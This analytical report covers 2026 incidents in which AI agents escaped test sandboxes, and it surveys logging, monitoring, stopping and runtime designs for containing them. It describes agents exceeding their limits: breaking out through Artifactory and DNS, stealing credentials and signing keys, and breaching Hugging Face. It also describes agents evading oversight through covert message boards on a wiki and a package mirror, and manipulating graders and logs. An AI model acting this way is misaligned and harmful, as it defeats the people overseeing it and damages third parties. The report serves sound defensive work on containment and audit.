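In OpenAI's longer-term design, high-risk code runs in sandboxes based on virtual machines, and two independent network layers restrict its traffic, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing any supporting service the code can still reach, so that none provides a less protected way out. Further controls are meant to stop a workload from changing its own network limits, and OpenAI is expanding its monitoring and its tools for halting evaluations.

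An episode on 9 July suggests that the restrictions on supporting services matter most among these changes. Two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted their test sandbox. One of them then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it, and it got out through Artifactory, one of those supporting services, instead. A stronger virtual machine might have prevented the takeovers, but the agents didn't need to control the virtual machine as long as they could exploit Artifactory from inside an intact sandbox.

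Modal, a cloud computing service, said that its platform and isolation also remained intact when the agents took over a customer's application running there and gained full control inside the customer's container. The container had internet access, so the agents relayed their traffic through it without having to escape.

Under the new design, high-risk workloads are no longer allowed to reach the internet directly or through another system, but some can still use a cached internet-access service for particular jobs. In May, agents used an earlier web cache to create a relay on Hugging Face with credentials they had found online. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July intrusion, but the May incident shows that agents can misuse an approved browsing service as well as a package service. The new service needs tight limits on what an agent can send through it, and one agent must not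 be able to use it to leave data for another.

### Other laboratories, and September

Other companies besides OpenAI had this problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some of its training. These disclosures make it harder to blame the problem on one company's unusual infrastructure. They don't show how often such escapes happen, because they cover only the cases that companies found and chose to report.

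Some of the other incidents involved no sandbox escape. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own hacking tests. Two of them came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the Hugging Face attack. In one of those two, the model reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. OpenAI explains that the agents in these tests had open internet access, and nobody had told them explicitly what they could use it for. A better container would have made no difference, because the testers had granted broad access without a policy on its use.

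Agents can also use websites outside their company's systems as message boards. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes OpenAI agents that posted on a public German wiki in June. Their posts included advice on getting around sandbox restrictions. When the administrator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". Removing Artifactory closes one storage channel, but agents can replace it with any website they can reach that lets visitors post.

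OpenAI paused training again in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an internal research model left a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that finds the network address for a name. An automatic stop also failed. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, adds that the agent had used DNS to reach a chatbot elsewhere. This route was well known, since attackers had already used DNS look-ups to steal keys from Claude Code. Many networks allow these look-ups because so much ordinary software needs them.

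The pause came within hours of a separate disclosure. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI was reviewing cases from the summer in which agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. In one case, agents found developer keys for a government data service but collected only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. An allowlist that included these sites would not have stopped either case.

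### Was containment hopeless, incomplete or neglected?

Some observers doubt that any containment can keep up with capable models. *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a review, argues that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic.

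An earlier case at OpenAI supports this worry. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, quotes the company's account of a model that was told to post its results only to Slack. Its benchmark instructions said to post them on GitHub, so the model spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and got through. Earlier models had given up on that step. A sandbox that contains one model can therefore fail to contain the next, even if nobody has changed it. In July the agents also found several flaws in Artifactory that its developer didn't know about, so no routine update could have fixed them beforehand.

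However, the agents never faced a boundary that covered every path. They didn't need an unknown flaw to start the message board in May. When one agent attacked the network controls directly in July, the controls held. The unknown flaws in Artifactory were so damaging because OpenAI had connected Artifactory to the internet and let hostile code use it. A store of packages copied in advance, with no outside connection, could have had the same flaws without giving the agents a way onto the internet.

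Several experts made similar criticisms. Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur who formerly worked at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have found a way to separate the test completely from the outside world (*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). He spoke before the technical report came out and acknowledged that he didn't know the details of the set-up. Dominic White of Orange Cyberdefense was harsher, blaming "embarrassingly basic flaws" (van Rooyen, 2026, *'Really embarrassing'*). That description is fair for the shared credential, but less fair for the previously unknown flaws in Artifactory.

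An agent in a completely separated environment can't finish a task that needs a package nobody copied in beforehand. In May, the agents that began leaving notes were those without a file they needed. A builder who seals the environment also has to give agents a way to report that a task can't be done, and reward them for using it.

Recorded Future, a security company, sees the incident mainly as a failure of governance. It accepts that OpenAI may have had to remove the behavioural safeguards to measure what the models could do. But it thinks OpenAI should then have strengthened everything else, with stricter network isolation, separate credentials, limits on resources and automatic termination when an agent crossed a boundary. Instead, OpenAI ran a deliberately less restrained model in an environment designed for ordinary research.

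The missed warnings support this criticism. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first internet access in late May and the alert on 19 July. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, criticises OpenAI's security team for doing nothing in May and applying a "band-aid" in July. OpenAI also left a publicly known Linux kernel flaw unpatched, and agents used it on 19 July to break out of a container on the company's own systems. OpenAI's technical report says early signals "could have" prompted an earlier response, while the accompanying post says they "should have".

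Acting on a warning would not have been enough by itself, though. On 5 July OpenAI shut down Artifactory, revoked credentials and fixed the flaws it had found, but agents were back on the internet about a day after the evaluations resumed. The flaws had been dangerous because every sandbox could reach a shared service that could itself reach the outside, and the repair left that arrangement in place. If OpenAI had stopped the evaluation on 27 June and then made the same repair, the intrusion might only have come later. Escalating the warning would have gained OpenAI two weeks, but a better reason to escalate warnings is that staff who understood the message board might have chosen a more thorough repair.

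The best explanation of how the agents got out is therefore that the boundary was incomplete, and they had so long to do it because the warnings were neglected. The incident doesn't show whether a complete boundary would have held, because OpenAI hadn't built one. It does count against designs that let capable agents use large general-purpose services and rely on those services having no undiscovered flaws. The DNS gap in September is a further reason for caution, because a model found this indirect route two months after OpenAI had begun to rebuild, when the company had every incentive to look for such routes itself.

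### What carries over to ordinary deployments

The July test differed greatly from normal product use. OpenAI had removed its production safeguards, trained the main model to be unusually persistent, and let some agents reason for much longer than its products allow. It had also given the agents a hacking task. The incident therefore can't show how often a company's coding agent would try to break out.

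The results are more informative about the boundary, which is supposed to hold whatever the model does. Transformer points out that models without safeguards also run inside AI companies, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks, prompts that reliably get around the safeguards on GPT-5.6. An attacker with such a prompt could make a protected agent behave more like the ones in July.

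The earliest attempts also came from tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent was filling in a spreadsheet that linked to files on Google Drive. The agent couldn't open them because it had no internet access, and after long reasoning it tried to make Artifactory fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file in Artifactory. The agent was a research model in training, without the safeguards of a finished product, but office documents often link to files that an agent can't open.

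Ordinary agents also share places where they can leave text for one another. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), compares the package cache with email, Slack and shared documents, through which planted instructions could spread among agents belonging to different people. A company can remove a package service from a research cluster, but an assistant that answers email needs access to email to do its job.

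## Can anyone tell what a long-running group of agents did, and stop it in time?

A company can't close every channel its agents might use to reach one another, so it also has to notice when they misuse a channel, work out what they did and stop them. In July 2026, after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in to its systems, OpenAI took four days to find that its own agents were responsible.

### Valid records that lead to nobody

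Suppose a customer's phone number turns up in the branch that fixed the date bug. The code host's log contains a valid token, a branch name and a time. If nobody can connect that push to a task a person authorised, the company has an attribution gap. Surapani and colleagues consider such a push more dangerous than one without a valid credential, because it passes every formal check. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments.

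The gap has three causes, and the bug fix can illustrate all of them. In one version, the orchestrator is itself an agent. It asks an investigator to find out why the program crashes, then passes the diagnosis to a programmer, which pushes the branch.

One cause is that events are hard to match across agents. The orchestrator's log may identify work by job number, the programmer's sandbox by process and the code host by token. Their clocks may differ by a few seconds, and ten programmers may push in the same minute. Unless every component copies a shared identifier into its log, an investigator has to guess which push belongs to which job.

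Part of the authorised task can also be lost when one agent hands work to another. If the developer asked for a fix that leaves valid dates alone, the orchestrator may drop that condition when it summarises the request for the programmer. Each agent has a valid identity and does what it was told, but the record of the push does not include what the developer approved.

Finally, operators have to keep all the logs until somebody needs them. If the code host keeps its logs for 90 days, the orchestrator for 30 and the sandbox for seven, an investigator can reconstruct the whole chain for only seven days. Agents may start misbehaving long before anyone notices. OpenAI eventually found that agents had written the first stray file to its package mirror on 20 April, 91 days before it connected the agents with the intrusion.

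The fields below, adapted from the list that Surapani and colleagues give, would let an investigator trace the push back to the developer.

| Field | Orchestrator's record | Investigator's record | Programmer's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised task | Task 81, in the developer's words | Task 81, same words | Task 81, same words |
| Acting for | The developer | The orchestrator, for the developer | The orchestrator, for the developer |
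| Permission at the time | Start helpers, read customer records, push one branch | Read crash reports and customer records | Push one branch |
| Action and inputs | Ask for the cause of the crash | Read one crash report and one customer record | Push a particular version of the branch |
| Result | The investigator starts | A diagnosis | The code host accepts the branch |
| Policy decision | Allowed, with the rule and its version | Allowed, with the rule and its version | Allowed, with the rule and its version |
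| Earlier records it relied on | The developer's request | The orchestrator's request | The investigator's diagnosis |

Leaving out one field can do more harm than leaving out many events. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant records, nobody can determine from those records whether the agents obeyed it. For example, if the company forbids customer data in branches, an auditor needs the last row of the table to find out that the fix drew on a customer's record, and logging ten times as many events without that field wouldn't help.

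The log should also include failed attempts. If a programmer agent's push is refused because it contains a phone number, the agent might disguise the number and try again. A log with only the second push would show nothing unusual.

### What a chain of hashes proves

An agent or an insider might alter a log to hide something. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable with a hash function, *H*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Each fingerprint covers both the new entry, *e*, and the previous fingerprint:

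h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i),

where ‖ means that the two are joined together. A toy version of *H* shows how this works. Give each entry a number, multiply the previous fingerprint by 10, add the entry's number and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. The first entry has no predecessor, so its previous fingerprint counts as 0.

| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
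|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Orchestrator starts the investigator | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Investigator reads a customer record | 34, changed to 35 | 57 | 58 |
| 3. Programmer pushes the branch | 56 | 44 | 54 |

Suppose an insider wants to hide which record the investigator read and changes 34 to 35. Anyone who recalculates the second fingerprint gets 58, but the log contains 57. If the insider corrects that too, the third fingerprint no longer matches, so the insider has to rewrite every fingerprint after the change. Someone who controls the whole log can do this and make it consistent again. Others can then detect the change only if someone else has kept a copy of the original final fingerprint, 44, where the insider can't change it.

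The toy function is easy to cheat, since changing 34 to 131 would leave the fingerprint at 57. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

A matching chain shows that nobody has altered, removed or reordered the entries since someone made the outside copy, but the log may still be incomplete. If the programmer uploaded a file by a route that the logging software doesn't cover, the log has no entry for the upload and all the fingerprints still match.

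The chain also can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If an attacker controls the harness and falsely records that the tests passed, the chain preserves that entry like any other.

It also does not prove that anyone authorised the action. Agents can sign their entries, but a signature shows only that whoever held a particular key signed. Surapani and colleagues distinguish this from proof that a person intended the specific effect, which nobody yet knows how to provide. The developer approved a general goal and a model chose the steps, and the model's choice leaves no cryptographic trace.

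### Agent Flight Recorder and Audita

Two 2026 designs build on chains like this one for different purposes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log that outsiders can check without trusting the company that runs the agents. Each record has eight fields: the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, what actually ran, its effects, the sources the agent used, the software versions and the agent that delegated the work.

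The recorder groups events into batches, usually of 100, and combines their hashes in pairs until one remains. An auditor can then confirm that an event belongs to a batch without seeing the other events in it. The recorder publishes a fingerprint of each batch on a public blockchain, where the company can't change it later.

In tests on a log of 10,000 entries, the chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine of ten positions. It missed changes to the last entry because each entry in this design stores the hash of the one before it, and no entry follows the last. Batching caught those changes. Only publication exposed a company that kept two internally consistent versions of its log to show to different people.

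The recorder added about 48 microseconds per event, which is negligible next to almost any tool call. Publishing 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a cheap secondary network, compared with $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. With batches of that size and one event per second, an intruder could rewrite up to 100 seconds of unpublished events. Bindschaedler and colleagues think an internal audit doesn't need a blockchain, and that a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is good enough.

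Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, go further and try to calculate how far each agent was responsible for a harmful outcome. Every message carries its author's signature, cites the earlier messages it acts on and states its intended effect. Audita's analysis has three steps:

1. It discards messages whose effects never contributed to the harm.
2. It looks for the smallest sets of messages whose removal would have prevented the harm, if necessary while holding some other messages fixed.
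3. It reruns the incident without those messages to confirm that the harm doesn't occur.

For a set *X* of messages and a set *W* that the analysis holds fixed, the degree of responsibility is

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|),

where |X| and |W| are the numbers of messages in each set. An agent gets the highest value from any set that includes one of its messages. Suppose two agents each put the same phone number in the branch. Removing either message alone changes nothing, so a simple test would clear both agents. The smallest set that prevents the leak contains both messages, so each agent gets 1/2.

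An agent that is responsible in this sense is culpable under Audita only if it also broke a duty that somebody had registered in advance. This protects an innocent agent when others arrange events so that it really does help cause harm. Hostile agents with valid keys did this in 600 simulated attacks, and Audita never found the innocent agent culpable. Du and Chen also prove that if agents can make honest mistakes while following all their duties, no auditor relying on the record alone can both clear every dutiful agent and catch every harmful error.

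| | Agent Flight Recorder | Audita |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Has anyone changed the record? | Which agents caused the harm, and how far? |
| Assumptions | At least one safeguard survives: the published fingerprints, the checkers' keys or a copy of the log elsewhere | Exact reruns are possible, all influence between agents passes through the recorded channel, and nobody steals a signing key |
| Measured cost | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, plus publication | Computation doubles with each additional candidate cause; about eight candidates fit into one second |
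| Tested on | Mostly synthetic logs, plus 38 events from real coding agents | Agents solving school maths problems, and simulated robot accidents |

Agent Flight Recorder's overhead looks manageable for large systems, but Audita's doesn't. If Audita's running time kept doubling with each added candidate, 20 candidates would take over an hour and 30 about seven weeks. The July incident involved well over a thousand agents. It also broke two of Audita's assumptions, because investigators can't rerun an attack on another company's servers and the agents communicated through a package mirror that nobody had intended as a message channel. To measure the effect of such hidden communication, Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination between agents in their test off the recorded channel. Audita then missed some of the responsibility but still never overstated any agent's share.

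### Finding the agent and the step

Most companies can't rerun an incident exactly, so they have to work from the log. Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs from failed multi-agent tasks, tests how well this works. Each log is labeled with the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error happened. In the 2025 results, the best methods used a language model to read the log and identify the agent and step. They found the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

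Du and Chen repeated the test with three such methods and Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024. The best method for identifying the agent was right 51.1% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 33.7% of the time. A simplified version of Audita that couldn't rerun anything scored 40.8% for agents and 32.1% for steps. Newer models would probably do better, but on these results an engineer who trusted the answer would look at the wrong step about two times in three.

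Asking which single agent caused a failure may also be too simple. In 58.7% of the benchmark's logs, an agent whose job was to check or direct the work stayed silent through the decisive error, but the benchmark labels a different agent as the cause. In over 95% of the failures in Du and Chen's own maths experiments, one agent made an error and another failed to catch it. Asking for a single culprit can also lead to false accusations. When Du and Chen gave language models simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, the models named someone every time, even though "none" was an available answer.

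### When the logs are missing

Keeping good records while agents are running adds little delay. Nian and colleagues tested a checkpoint that examines each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record of the decision. The checkpoint added 8.3 milliseconds to a typical call. It reliably recorded which agent made the call, but only part of the chain of agents and people behind the call. The researchers built the checkpoint themselves and have not yet tried a complete audit on a deployed system.

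Sometimes only the agents' text survives, for example because someone pasted it into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to mark the text itself. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice among likely next words. An auditor who has all the keys can check which one best fits each stretch of text and find where one agent took over from another.

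In the first of two tests, groups of four to six agents were connected in a star, a chain or a tree, and the auditor had to identify which agent produced each token (a word or piece of a word). The method was right for 81.8–86.7% of tokens, compared with 73–77% for the best method without a hidden signal and 74–84% for existing watermarks adapted to the task.

The other test used the Who&When logs with the agents' names removed. The auditor had to work out who wrote what, then name the agent that caused the failure. It was right 21.5–24.5% of the time, compared with 0–4.2% when the text carried no signal. These scores are much lower than in the first test because the task is different and harder. Even with the names left in, the same methods scored only 33–54%.

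The hidden signal is a useful backup for logs but a poor replacement. Every agent has to cooperate in advance, and heavy rewriting gradually removes the signal. It can identify who wrote a passage, but an agent's most harmful action may be a command of two or three words, probably too short to carry a detectable signal.

### What isolation hides and logs expose

Companies often use endpoint detection and response software to detect suspicious activity on their computers. The virtual machine that confines Claude Cowork's agent also blocks this software from monitoring what happens inside, so the whole virtual machine appears as one opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. The logs can help an investigation, but they come too late to stop an agent while it is acting.

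A monitor inside the virtual machine would record more than one outside it, but an agent that gained full control of the machine could switch the monitor off or feed it false data. Monitoring at the harness and the network proxy is harder to tamper with if both run outside the machine, but it records only the commands going in and the connections coming out. A builder who wants strong isolation should probably monitor both inside and outside, and trust the outside record if the two disagree.

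More detailed logs are riskier to keep. According to Surapani and colleagues, a complete log may contain the full task, the agent's reasoning, personal data and details of access tokens, which makes it a valuable target for thieves. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but privacy law pushes companies to keep less personal data. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event's contents with a separate key, so an auditor investigating three events can get the keys to only those three. But if a court forces the company to hand over the key for a whole batch, everything in that batch becomes readable.

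The basic records need little storage, about 51 megabytes per 100,000 events in Agent Flight Recorder, but the files, web pages and messages that agents read can need far more. Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping full histories for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. This is difficult because an action that looks harmless may turn out to matter later, as the first notes on OpenAI's package mirror did.

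Deciding whether to record the agents' reasoning is particularly difficult. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out of their records because it varies between models, raises privacy concerns, and a model's provider may forbid customers to log it. But OpenAI's new monitoring depends on reading it, because it can reveal an agent's plans before the agent acts on them. A company may therefore need one record for catching misconduct, which it deletes quickly, and a less detailed one for settling disputes, which it keeps.

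Logs can also carry prompt injections, since they contain text that attackers wrote. If a company uses an agent to search its logs, that agent may follow instructions in them, much as Anthropic's Slack-reading agents might have followed the phishing prompt that staff posted. Even a careful search may find nothing suspicious. Anthropic warns that after an injection leads an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised call. To detect the theft, an investigator needs to know what the agent read just before the call.

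### Too much for people to read

The outside inquiry into the July incident shows how much material investigators may have to read. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that the three researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files posted by agents to go through, as well as 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. If they had split the messages and files equally and worked ten hours a day, each would have had about nine seconds per item, with no time left for the transcripts.

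The researchers relied heavily on AI agents for the inquiry, including one that had taken part in the attack. Cotra said they didn't believe this agent had deceived them but couldn't confirm that it hadn't. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". The inquiry concentrated on 7–13 July, although the agents had begun misusing the package mirror in the spring.

The investigators probably had to use agents to read the logs, but it was not ideal to use one that was itself under investigation. Investigators can reduce the risk by giving the same material to models from different developers and by checking a random sample themselves. If agents mislabelled 5% of the messages and a person checked 100 at random, the chance of finding at least one mistake would be 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. That sample would probably still miss a deception that affected only a few crucial messages.

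### From alarm to pause

An investigation can take weeks, but a group of agents can do serious harm in hours. OpenAI received an alarm in time, on 27 June, but its staff let the evaluation continue. The company has since changed its monitoring and its rule for responding.

OpenAI's monitors now look for signs of misconduct in agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a flag, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, the responders let the activity continue even though they knew it was real, which the new rule would have expected them to pause.

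With 30 minutes for the notification and another 30 for the decision, a pause could come an hour after the first flag. In July, that would have been quick enough to prevent some of the harm but not all. Agents first got Hugging Face's production servers to reveal their configuration at 04:38 on 11 July, and within 26 minutes working credentials were on the message board for other agents to use. The agents took much longer, though less than 13 hours, to go from running code in one part of Hugging Face's system to controlling several clusters of machines.

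An hour's delay therefore matters less if the first warning comes early. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents had reached the internet and set up their new message board on 8 July, about three days before the breach. But OpenAI revised the monitoring with this incident in mind, so the claim is weaker evidence of how well the monitoring would catch something new.

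The monitoring works best if agents reason openly. OpenAI found that these models were very explicit in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the automated graders. They sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their own outputs and message logs, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. Cotra told Axios that even after finding the answers, the agents kept trying to understand and manipulate the system that scored them and might catch them cheating. Agents could try to do the same to a monitor, so the monitor and its logs should be out of their reach.

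False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose a company runs 20,000 agents a day and its monitor wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000. Staff would get 20 false alerts a day, each of which could interrupt useful work. They might start dismissing alerts too quickly, as users do with approval prompts. Pausing agents automatically after the most serious alerts would avoid relying on tired staff. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations if nobody responds to a page. But an automatic stop can also fail, as one did during the company's September incident.

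### What a stop has to reach

Ending an agent's process leaves much of what it started in place.

| What can remain | Why it matters | What the stop has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Helper agents | They may run on other machines and start helpers themselves | Follow the delegation records and end every one |
| Scheduled jobs | They can start a new agent hours or days later | Suspend schedules and empty the queues |
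| Issued credentials | They may work from anywhere until they expire | Revoke them, along with any key that can create more |
| Half-finished changes | Other people and programs may act on them | Complete them, reverse them or set them apart |

OpenAI's clean-up on 20 July involved all of these except, as far as its report shows, scheduled jobs. Responders shut down six groups of containers that the models had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on the main research model's family was shut down. Six days later, the company found and stopped another version of the model that was still receiving a little traffic.

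Credentials can be harder to remove than agents. On 9 July, agents obtained year-long access tokens for the package mirror. Four days later, they stole the key the mirror used to sign administrator tokens. They left a copy of the key, with code for using it, where anyone who could reach the mirror could read it without logging in. On 19 July, agents running a different model found these files and made themselves a new administrator token. Revoking the old tokens would not have prevented this, because anyone with the signing key could make more. OpenAI had to replace the key and find every copy of the tools that used it.

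Stopping agents may also require action on systems that belong to someone else. The agents left a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. Shutting down every agent at OpenAI would not have stopped the script. Only Hugging Face could remove it, so a company that stops its agents should immediately tell anyone whose systems they may have reached.

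Surapani and colleagues regard revocation that covers helper agents, cached data and pending calls as an unsolved problem. It is easier when agents can act only through a few controlled exits, because the runtime can close those exits first. In the bug-fix example, the egress proxy would refuse all new requests from the task, then the orchestrator would stop the programmer agent and its helpers and cancel their scheduled work. This order matters because an agent that is still running can create new helpers while staff are shutting down the old ones.

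Staff also need to preserve evidence before they delete anything. If OpenAI's responders had simply deleted the files that agents had stored with another company, they might have taken longer to connect their agents to the intrusion.

Reversing what the agents did is often the hardest part. On 13 July, agents changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and opened a draft request to merge the change. The request was closed and the branch deleted before the change reached production, but opening the request had already started an automated process that ran the agents' code. Similarly, deleting the coding agent's branch doesn't undo a build that the push has started, or make a phone number private again once somebody has read it.

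The runtime can help by delaying effects that nobody can reverse. If every branch waited an hour before the build system ran it with access to deployment keys, a pause under OpenAI's new rule could come in time. Harmless fixes would also wait an hour, so a company would probably want to limit the delay to builds that hold such keys.

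## Has anyone built a complete secure runtime, and how could it be tested?

A complete runtime would meet all eight requirements set out at the start: isolation, mediated network access, credentials out of the agent's reach, bounded delegation, task-specific permission, control of data flow, a trustworthy record and a reliable stop. Two research designs from 2026 aim to meet nearly all of them, and companies run products that meet some. No published evidence shows that any of these systems meets all eight.

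### What most agent software does

Ordinary practice is far behind the designs. Hu (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, examined 70 publicly available agent projects. Hu found them through keyword searches, earlier papers and leads from projects already on the list, and fixed the list on 23 March 2026. The source code was open for 67, and for the other three Hu used public material, including a leaked copy of Claude Code. AI agents located the relevant files, and people made the final classifications. A recheck of 15 projects agreed with the original entries 94% of the time.

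| Isolation | Share of projects | Security log | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | None | 40% |
| Separate process | 45% | Plain text log | 35% |
| Container | 31% | Structured log of who did what, and when | 20% |
| WebAssembly sandbox | 7% | Tamper-evident log | 5% |

WebAssembly is a format for programs that can use only the functions the surrounding software gives them. A separate process provides much weaker isolation, since it can normally read whatever its user can read. So in 62% of the projects, little or nothing would stop hostile code.

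Both halves of the table describe the same projects. Containers or WebAssembly appear in 38% of them and a structured or tamper-evident log in 25%, so at most a quarter have both. Hu also found that 70% of the projects can start helper agents. Since 40% keep no security log, at least 10% can start helpers without recording security events.

These figures give a hobby project the same weight as a popular product because they count projects rather than users. They also include features that exist in the code but that people may not turn on. Hu's four levels of isolation don't include microVMs, which are the best default for unattended work on strangers' code.

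### AgentKernel: one layer around everything

*AgentKernel* proposes a mandatory layer between agents and everything they use. Its main example has an orchestrator that asks one agent to review a code change and another to deploy the change if the review is good. An attacker has planted an instruction in a comment on the change. The design would handle this as follows:

1. Each agent has a signed identity card that states who built it, what code it runs, who operates it, where it runs, and the most it may ever do. A local service called the Agent Kernel holds the agent's private key.
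2. When the orchestrator starts the reviewer, the Agent Kernel issues a card with a subset of the orchestrator's permissions. Cancelling the orchestrator's card cancels the reviewer's too.
3. Before the reviewer's model reads the comment, the system labels its source, searches it for known attack phrases, has a small language model look for manipulation, and checks the conversation for attacks spread over several turns.
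4. If the reviewer saves a summary, the memory store labels it according to the passages that support it.
5. Before the deployer runs a tool, a set of rules works out which files and addresses the tool may use. In doubtful cases a language model helps to decide. The system installs the resulting list in the host's operating-system kernel, where it also binds every process that the tool starts.
6. Afterwards, the system compares a signed record of what ran with what the agent had planned.

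The enforcement points are the list installed in the host's kernel and three adapters through which agents reach models, tools and storage. The paper's formal list of the trusted computing base (TCB) contains the Agent Kernel, a remote registry that signs the identity cards, the adapters, the host kernel's checking mechanism and the cryptography. Its discussion of limitations adds the language models from steps 3 and 5. The TCB therefore excludes the agent's own model but includes two others, which brings in the problems of using a model as a monitor.

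Step 4 labels each item separately because, if every memory from a session took the strictest label in that session, one web page could make all the session's notes unusable. But an attacker who can blur the line between trusted and untrusted passages may get a label that is too permissive, and the paper treats reliable separation of passages as an open problem.

The design's strongest claim is that no tool can exceed its list, whatever the tool's code does. This holds only if the adapters are the only route to models, tools and storage, which the paper leaves deployers to ensure. The claim therefore assumes complete mediation, the premise that failed at OpenAI. The paper also allows builders to install AgentKernel as a library inside the agent's software, yet it criticises a Microsoft toolkit because its policy engine shares a process with the agent. An embedded AgentKernel would seem to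 have the same weakness unless its important parts ran elsewhere.

The paper leaves formal proofs to later work and describes speed and security measurements as pending. It rates AgentKernel against six existing systems, but the ratings are its own, and they compare a written design with software that people can run and attack.

### AgenticOS: take the general-purpose functions away

On an ordinary operating system, a program that may open files, start other programs and make connections can combine these abilities into almost anything. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, propose giving agents none of them. Most of the researchers work at Tencent. An agent in their system could call only named operations, such as fetching data from a listed site or applying a patch. For the bug fix, the system would work like this:

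1. The task begins with a Manifest, which lists the documents the agent may read, the sites it may contact, its tools and outputs, and the points where a person must confirm.
2. A builder program called Weaver checks the agent's code against the Manifest and assembles a runtime that contains only the declared operations. If the Manifest lists no network access, the runtime contains no networking functions.
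3. The agent runs in an isolated "capsule". Underneath, a minimal kernel called the Ghost Kernel keeps the capsules' memory apart, allocates processor time and records fingerprints of the software loaded into each capsule.
4. Every request goes to a component called the Logic Shutter. It compares the request with the Manifest, the labels on the data and the agent's earlier calls, and logs its decision.
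5. A gateway carries out approved requests. It holds the credentials and handles the network protocols, so the agent never builds a raw network message.

The Logic Shutter and the gateway are the main enforcement points at run time, and Weaver enforces the policy beforehand. The Ghost Kernel could be small enough to verify, which is one of Anderson's requirements. But the TCB also includes the hardware, the Logic Shutter, Weaver, the gateway and the library of permitted operations, all of which have to be correct. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the Logic Shutter would be more complex than the Ghost Kernel, and suggest splitting it into separately isolated pieces.

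The Manifest must also be correct, and the paper is unclear about where it comes from. The paper assumes that Manifests come from a trusted source, but also describes the agent submitting its own. If the agent writes the Manifest, a hijacked agent can ask for too much. A person or another program writing it would still have to translate a sentence about empty date fields into a precise policy.

The design would suit coding agents poorly. It forbids arbitrary commands but includes an operation called `RunUnitTest`, and a test file can contain any code. Running that code would still require the kind of sandbox the design was meant to improve on. Existing tools such as git also couldn't run unmodified inside a capsule. Zhao and colleagues call AgenticOS "a conceptual architecture" and report no implementation or measurements.

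### Agentao: a smaller boundary with working code

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, attempt much less and have released their code. Agentao is a harness that a developer embeds in another application, called the host. Its boundary lies between the two: the model proposes tool calls, and the host's rules determine which of them run. For each proposed call, Agentao makes these checks in order:

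1. It refuses actions that are always forbidden.
2. In read-only mode, it refuses any tool that isn't marked as read-only.
3. It applies prohibitions set for this particular run, then the host's rules, then the rules of the current permission mode.
4. If no rule applies, it asks for confirmation when the tool is marked as needing it, and otherwise allows the call.

Step 4 departs from Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing whatever the policy doesn't explicitly permit. If no rule covers a tool and its author forgets to mark it as needing confirmation, the tool runs. Jin and colleagues themselves warn that tool descriptions may be incomplete, out of date or deliberately misleading.

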